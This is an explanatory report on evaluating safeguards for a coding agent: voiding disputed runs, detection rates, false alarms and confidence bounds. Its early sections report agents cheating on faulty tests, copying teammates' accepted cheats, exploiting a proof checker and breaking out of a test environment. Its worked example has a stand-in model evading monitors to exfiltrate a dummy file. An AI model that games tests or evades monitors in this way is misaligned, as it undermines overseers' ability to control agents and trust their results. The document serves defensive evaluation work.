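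The break-in still showed that the test's containment was too weak for these models, though that was not the question OpenAI had asked. It doesn't establish how often the same models would attack somebody in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software of its public product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI's security staff had a warning on 27 June, when an alert led them to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the package store as a message board. They advised that the run did not need to stop. The coding-agent evaluators should write down beforehand that they will halt the test as soon as a stand-in leaves the systems on its list.

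### How cheating spreads between agents

The Hugging Face case cannot show how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to persuade.

Experiments can separate the two explanations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. It could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed. In the team experiments, agents could also read a file listing their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

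| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the file was still empty and gave them no example. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty file but did not receive the sentence.

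Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Results varied a good deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The percentages may therefore not apply to other work. But the comparison between agents that differed only in what they had seen is strong evidence that seeing the example caused the cheating.

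Google DeepMind saw something similar without planting a cheat. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents that worked on 71 mathematical problems with instructions not to cheat. One found a flaw in the program that checked proofs. Accepted proofs went automatically into a shared library, where other agents could study the trick. According to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026), the trick spread in 27 minutes and 14% of the agents cheated, but about a quarter reported the problem.

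In the coding-agent test, one flaw can therefore produce many successes. Copies of the stand-in may exchange messages, but if their notes carry over between runs, a forgotten test account that one copy finds may determine the result of every later run. The evaluators should erase the notes between runs unless the scenario needs them.

They also need to do more than mark a bad run as invalid, since a third of Vaid's agents cheated even after a reviewer had rejected the example cheat. Starting again with fresh copies works better. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty file.

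Warnings also help. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate's message about the faulty test cut cheats from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. The evaluators can give the stand-in a way to report flaws in the test and tell it that wins that exploit them will not count.

### Shortcuts that exist in the real system too

If the stand-in gets the dummy file out through a backup service that the evaluators had forgotten about, that counts as a finding. The company's real repositories use the same service, so the real agent could have done the same thing. The monitor's builders may call the result unfair because the evaluators never meant to test the service, but it may be the most valuable finding of the round because nobody was guarding that route.

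Evaluators who measure a model's ability often count cheating as failure. METR does this as standard, and it makes sense when the question is whether the model can do the task properly. In a control evaluation, counting cheating as failure would credit the safeguards with stopping attacks they did not stop. A run that the attacker won through a flaw in the test should be void, counting as a success for neither the attacker nor the safeguards.

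The runs affected by the Hugging Face break-in would be void as a measure of how well a model exploits a given weakness. They would still count as successes for the attackers in a test of whether OpenAI's research systems could contain hostile agents, because the package store and the route to the internet were part of those systems.

The white team can judge every disputed run by asking whether the outcome would have been the same if the real agent had done the same thing in ordinary work. The run counts if the answer is yes and is void if it is no. If nobody can tell, the evaluators try the disputed step in an exact copy of the real system. If that doesn't settle it, they decide against the company by counting a doubtful win for the attacker as a success and voiding a doubtful win for the safeguards. This may make the safeguards look somewhat worse than they are, but in a safety case that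 is safer than making them look better.

| What decided the run | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The stand-in used an account that the evaluators had created for the test and forgotten to close | Void |
| It used a backup service that the real repositories also have | Success for the attacker |
| It falsified the evaluators' record, but the file never left | Void |
| It reached a real weakness in a system outside its written list | Halt the run, repeat the step in a copy, and count it if it works there |
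| The monitor raised an alert only because the account had an odd name | Void |
| The test server crashed before the safeguards had to act | Void |

A run should still count when a broken tool made the task impossible, although this case is harder to judge. If the stand-in found the backup service only because the broken tool had blocked every other way of working, the real agent might never have looked for it. But the weakness is real, and real tools break too. The evaluators are also asking what a hostile agent could do, and such an agent would not need a broken tool to make it look.

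### A procedure for disputed runs

1. **Written rules.** Before the closed round, the evaluators write down what counts as a release of the file, which systems are off limits and how they will decide disputes. The red team and the monitor's builders can both object at this stage, when neither knows whom a rule will favour.
2. **Full logs.** The evaluators record every action of the stand-in, every alert and everything that leaves the network. They keep a copy where neither the stand-in nor the monitor can change it.
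3. **Review.** Someone reads the record of every success and of a random sample of failures. AISI reviews records by hand before it publishes a capability result. It found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. An AI reader can help to find the important passages, but it should not be a copy of the stand-in.
4. **A ruling by the white team.** Two members judge each doubtful run separately and write down their reasons. If they disagree, the outside reviewer, who can already throw out the whole result, decides. Nobody calculates the final score until all the rulings are in.
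5. **Both scores.** The company reports the score before and after the rulings, and says how many runs it removed and why.

Reviewing only the attacker's successes can remove wins but not add any, so it can only make the safeguards look better. Reading some of the failures corrects for this. Evaluators may be tempted to skip the failures because there are more of them and because each success is bad news for the company.

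METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the company should publish both scores: a reader who sees only one can't tell how much the result depends on how cheating is counted. METR was estimating how long a software task, measured in hours of human work, the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. When METR left out the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, but the margin of error ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

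### The coding agent's disputed runs

Suppose the company's closed round has 200 runs, ten for each of the 20 held-out attack families. The attacker gets the dummy file out in 30 runs, a raw success rate of 15%. The white team reviews all 30 successes and a random 50 of the 170 failures.

| What the review found | Runs | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| **Successes (all 30)** | | |
| The stand-in got past the safeguards with the agent's normal access | 16 | Success |
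| It used the forgotten backup service | 4 | Success |
| It used an account left over from setting up the test | 8 | Void |
| The reviewers could not settle the matter | 2 | Success |
| **Failures (50 of 170)** | | |
| The safeguards stopped a harmful act | 30 | Stopped |
| The monitor reacted only to the wording of the test tasks | 14 | Void |
| The test environment broke | 6 | Void |

The eight runs with the leftover account all trace back to one copy of the stand-in, which found the account and mentioned it in notes that the evaluators had failed to erase. Seven later runs then used the account.

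If the white team had reviewed only the successes, it would have removed these eight runs and reported 22 successes in 192 runs, or 11%. But 20 of the 50 failures it sampled were also void. If the same share holds for all 170 failures, about 68 were void and the safeguards stopped only about 102 attacks. The attacker would then have succeeded in 22 of 124 valid runs, or 18%. Because the team read only a sample of the failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 21%.

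With so many void failures, the white team should read the other 120 records instead of relying on the estimate. The company should also replace the void runs, since the attacks in them may have been harder or easier to stop than the rest. Before starting the new runs, it has to close the leftover account and rewrite the test tasks. The new runs should use the reserve, because staff may have seen some of the old attacks. The reserve has ten families with ten runs each, which is enough to replace the roughly 76 void runs.

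In the meantime, the company can report a raw rate of 15%, an adjusted rate of about 18%, and the table. Readers who think the four runs with the backup service should be void can then calculate the alternative rate, which is 18 successes in 120 runs, or 15%.

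## Scoring the result

After the white team rules on the disputed runs, the evaluators must decide what to count. The choice matters because the same monitor can have a detection rate of 30% by one measure and 83% by another.

### What to count

| Measure | What the evaluators count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps detected | Harmful steps that the monitor flagged, out of all harmful steps | An alert after the file has left counts as much as one before |
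| Campaigns detected | Runs with at least one alert | One late alert is enough |
| Time to detection | Time or steps from the first harmful act until staff confirm the attack | It leaves out attacks that nobody noticed |
| Harm completed | Runs in which the dummy file left the company | It does not show which safeguard failed |
| False alarms | Honest tasks that the monitor flagged, out of all honest tasks | A small percentage can be a very large number |
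| Cost to ordinary work | Honest tasks that the safeguards blocked or delayed, and the hours staff spent on alerts | Evaluators who look only at the attacks will miss it |

For a safety case, completed harm matters most. But when the file is not released, either staff confirmed the attack and stopped the agent, or an access limit blocked the attempt without anyone noticing, and a real agent could try again. Let *r* be the share of runs that end in release and *c* the share that end in confirmed detection. If attempts are independent, an agent that keeps trying until it either releases the file or is detected will release it with probability *r*/(*r* + *c*). With 11 releases, 34 confirmed detections and 55 unnoticed failures in 100 runs, that probability is 11/45, or 24%, more than twice the 11% rate per run.

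Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, advises researchers to measure each stage of detection separately. For example, if the logs contain 90% of the harmful steps, the monitor flags 60% of those, and staff act on 80% of the flagged steps, then staff act on only about 43% of all harmful steps.

Staff may also notice an attack without understanding it. In MITRE's cyber games, Strom and colleagues wanted the blue team to list the computers and accounts the intruder had taken over, the techniques it had used and its objective. If the blue team misses one account, the intruder can use it to come back. The coding-agent evaluators can check whether staff identified every copy of the agent that took part and worked out which file the attack targeted.

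### Steps and campaigns

If a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each step of a five-step attack, and its successes are independent, it misses all five steps with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so it detects 83% of attacks. If it always catches or misses the five steps together, it detects only 30%. The detection rate per step is 30% in both cases, so evaluators can't calculate the detection rate per attack from it and have to count detected attacks directly.

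An 83% detection rate includes alerts that come too late. If the file leaves at the fifth step and staff need one step's time to respond, only an alert in the first three steps helps. The chance of such an alert is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

In the 2022 round of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, Shen and colleagues found that some products blocked attacks only after the attacker's intent was plain. They examined two attacks, each blocked by 21 of 22 products (95.5%), and chose the step in each at which the intent became plain. By that step, 19 products had blocked the first attack, but only about half had blocked the second. Blocking very early is not always better, since a product that acts before the intent is clear may also stop legitimate work.

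Results from the same round suggest that defences detect later steps of an attack more easily when they have data on earlier ones. MITRE split one connected attack into separate protection tests, which gave the products less context for each part. In a test with only two steps, 54.5% of products blocked the attack. Shen and colleagues attribute this low rate partly to the missing context, but the attackers also used stealthier methods in some of these tests, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

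Average detection times can also mislead, because they leave out missed attacks. Suppose one monitor catches five of ten attacks, after 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15 minutes, with a median of 10. A second monitor catches the same five at the same times and four more after two hours. Its median is 15 minutes, so it looks slower although it is better. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the share of all attacks that staff confirmed before the file left.

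### False alarms when attacks are rare

In a large deployment, agents might complete a million honest tasks and ten harmful ones a month. If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, staff receive nine true alerts and 10,000 false ones. The probability that a given alert is real is

P(harmful | alert) = (10 × 0.90) / (10 × 0.90 + 1,000,000 × 0.01) = 9 / 10,009 ≈ 0.09%.

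Perfect detection would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 0.1%. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million honest tasks.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the base-rate problem for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a third of the alerts would be false. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore a system that was wrong much more often than that. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

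Even attentive staff may not have time to read every alert. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, a month's 10,009 alerts take 834 hours to read, which is work for about five full-time people. If each alert instead takes half an hour because the agent's record is long, the company needs about 31 people. If its staff can read only 1,000 alerts, chosen at random, they will see on average 0.9 of the nine real ones. The company's detection rate is then 9%, even though the monitor's is still 90%.

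A second, slower check can reduce the load. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, staff receive about eight true alerts and 100 false ones. Overall detection falls from 90% to 81%, which may be a good trade. But this calculation assumes the two checks make mistakes independently. If both use the same model, they may well be wrong about the same tasks.

The company can't use its test results directly to estimate what share of alerts will be real in ordinary work, because attacks are far more common in the test. With 200 attacks and 200 honest tasks, the same monitor would raise 180 true alerts and two false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be real. The evaluators should measure the detection rate on the attacks and the false-alarm rate on ordinary work, then combine them using a realistic number of attacks. Nobody knows that number for scheming models, so the evaluators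 should try several.

Accuracy, the share of all tasks that the monitor classifies correctly, is useless here. The monitor above is 99% accurate, while one that never raises an alert is 99.999% accurate.

The term "false-alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Erbacher found researchers using it for several different quantities, and some compared their results without noticing. Depending on the definition, the rate for this one monitor could be:

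- 1%, the share of honest tasks it flags
- 99.9%, the share of its alerts that are false
- 10%, the share of attacks it misses
- 5.5%, the average of the first and third figures
- 11%, their sum

The false positive rate also depends on whether the unit is a step or a task. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 4.9% of honest five-step tasks. A report should therefore give the counts and state the unit.

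Defenses can disrupt ordinary work as well as take up staff time with alerts. In the 2025 ATT&CK Evaluations, products from three of the 11 vendors blocked activity in a test that contained nothing malicious, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. If the coding agent's monitor delays honest changes, the evaluators should record how many it delays and for how long.

### Averages against an attacker who can choose

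Suppose the monitor catches five kinds of attack 98% of the time and a sixth kind 40% of the time. An attacker who picks a kind at random is caught (5 × 98 + 40)/6, or about 88%, of the time, but one who knows to use the sixth kind is caught only 40% of the time. The result for the sixth kind is therefore closer to the maximum of *h*(*s*), which is what a control evaluator wants to know.

The average also depends on which kinds of attack the red team includes. Adding four more kinds that the monitor catches 98% of the time would raise the average to 92% without improving the safeguards. Evaluators should therefore report the result for each family of attacks beside the average. Shen and colleagues give such a breakdown for the nine protection tests in the 2022 round, where the share of products that blocked the attack averaged 78% but ranged from 52.9% to 95.5%.

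The worst result among many attack families is partly bad luck. If a monitor's true catch rate is 90% in each of 20 families, and evaluators run each family ten times, there is a 77% chance that at least one family will show a catch rate of 70% or lower. Before evaluators report that a monitor is unusually weak against one family, they should rerun that family against the same version of the monitor. They should exclude the original ten runs from the new estimate, because those runs are the reason they picked the family.

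A real model may not know which kind of attack is most likely to succeed, which is a reason to publish the average score as well as the worst case. But a safety case that relies on the model's ignorance has to defend that assumption.

### When no attack succeeds

A company whose safeguards stop every attack will be tempted to report an attack success rate of zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) observed the same temptation among surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to those who reported operations without complications.

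If the true success rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising this becomes. The 95% upper bound, which the evaluators already used to decide how many families to hold out, is the value of *p* at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 60 attacks this gives 4.9%. The surgeons' shortcut, 3/*n*, gives 5%. It works for *n* above 30.

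The formula assumes that the attacks are independent. If the 60 attacks are ten variants of each of six ideas, and variants of the same idea always succeed or fail together, the company has effectively made only six trials. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of language-model tests, likewise treats a group of perfectly correlated results as a single observation.

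In most cases, the results from variants of the same idea are partly correlated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics. If there are *n* trials in total, each idea has *m* variants, and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

| Correlation between variants | Effective trials | Upper bound on success rate |
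|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The two middle rows are approximations, and Kaur recommends modeling the correlation directly when it is substantial. The evaluators can't estimate the correlation from runs that all failed, since identical results don't show which attacks tend to succeed together. They can estimate it from the open rounds, where some attacks succeeded, or use the cautious figure of six trials.

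Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert as a single trial if each attempt builds on what the last one revealed. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. A run in which the stand-in takes a thousand actions is therefore one trial.

The bound also applies to each family of attacks. If all ten attacks in a family fail, the success rate for that kind of attack could still be as high as 26%, and the company would need 29 failures and no successes to bring the bound below 10%. A claim about the weakest kind of attack therefore takes many more runs than a claim about the average.

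The strength of the evidence from a failed attack also depends on the attacker. In Kaur's illustration, a red team succeeds 90% of the time if a system is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. One failed attack then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, because failure is nine times as likely against an acceptable system. If the red team would instead succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable system, one failure reduces the odds by only a third.

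Kaur recommends estimating the first of these rates with a positive control, in which the evaluators know that a weakness exists. The company can put a flaw into a copy of its safeguards and measure how often the stand-in exploits it. This supplements the earlier strength check, which did not require the stand-in to find a flaw in the safeguards.

### Comparing one score with another

In adversary emulation, as Le describes it, a team writes a plan in advance, carries it out identically against each configuration and scores what the defences produced, so the configurations can be compared. Le finds moderate evidence that test networks are effective for controlled experiments, but limited evidence that their results carry over to working networks, because researchers seldom state precisely which features of the real network they have reproduced.

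Ordinary penetration tests are much harder to compare. Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people for *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* and found that clients received "ambiguous and inconsistent services". They trace the problem to the beginning and end of engagements, and suggest that the industry may need common standards for those stages more than for the attack itself. If only one firm's testers were allowed to deceive staff, a client learns little from comparing that firm's count of successful break-ins with another's.

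In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can meaningfully compare two attack success rates from AI red teaming only if both estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement. Researchers have to specify the attackers' goals and constraints, what counts as success and how they combine repeated attempts. For example, an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. If one company reports 5% per attempt and another reports 40% over ten attempts, their safeguards may be equally good.

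Shen and colleagues note that MITRE changed how it counted detections. In earlier rounds it sometimes recorded several for one step, but in 2022 it kept only the most informative one. The coding-agent evaluators should keep their counting rules fixed between closed rounds, or rescore the old records if they change the rules.

Developers often publish too little for others to check their results. Kaur looked at nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. It came from Anthropic's description of Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

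### A results statement for the coding agent

A score supports a claim about how one defence performed against particular attackers who made a particular effort. It does not show that the agent is honest, or that a stronger model would do no better against that defence.

The company should decide in advance which result would count as failure. Le recommends this for any evaluation, since a test that can only turn out well is not an evaluation. Here, the company counts the result as a failure if the file gets out in more than 5% of runs overall or in more than two of ten runs in any one family.

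The white team reads all the records from its first closed round and voids 80 of the 200 runs, leaving 22 releases in the remaining 120. The company then blocks the forgotten backup service. This changes the safeguards, so the evaluators report the 100 replacement runs separately.

In those runs, the stand-in releases the file 11 times. One family succeeds six times in ten, one succeeds twice, three succeed once each and five never do. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would be about 5% to 17%. The method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which allows for similar results within a family, widens it to about 0% to 22%. Even this wider interval is rough with ten families. In the simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

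The evaluators' statement fits on a page.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| **Result** | The stand-in got the dummy file out in 11 of 100 runs, and in 6 of 10 with its most successful family of attacks. The safeguards failed both limits. |
| **Safeguards** | Version 2 of the access limits, monitor and staff procedures, with the backup service blocked and normal staffing. |
| **Attacker** | A copy of the coding agent's own model, which the evaluators trained to attack. It wanted only the dummy file and began with the agent's normal permissions. |
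| **Evidence of strength** | It removed the file in 19 of 20 runs without safeguards. It exploited a flaw that the evaluators had planted in a copy of the safeguards in 17 of 20. |
| **Effort** | Ten held-out families with ten runs each, and up to 40 million tokens per run. In rehearsal, doubling this budget raised the success rate only from 34% to 35%. |
| **Concessions** | The stand-in had a general description of the monitor, old tasks of the same kind, and notes from an honest copy that had worked in the repositories for several weeks. |
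| **Other outcomes** | Staff confirmed 77 attacks before the file left. The access limits blocked 12 without anyone noticing. An agent that kept trying would succeed about 12.5% of the time if its attempts were independent. |
| **Uncertainty** | About 0% to 22% for the overall rate, and perhaps wider. For the most successful family, 26% to 88%. |
| **Ordinary work** | The monitor flagged 200 of 20,000 honest tasks. Staff spent about 100 hours on these alerts, and 30 tasks waited more than a day. |
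| **Exclusions** | None of these 100 runs was void. The first round, against version 1, had 80 void runs and 22 releases in the other 120. Neither score covers an attacker with the monitor's full instructions or early access to the file's repository. |
| **Expiry** | The company must repeat the test if it changes the agent's model, its tools or the safeguards, or if alerts outgrow the time staff have to read them. |

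Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the family with six successes. If every family had a true success rate of 20%, the most the company was willing to accept, at least one of the ten would reach six successes only about 6% of the time. The company should repair the weakness behind those attacks.
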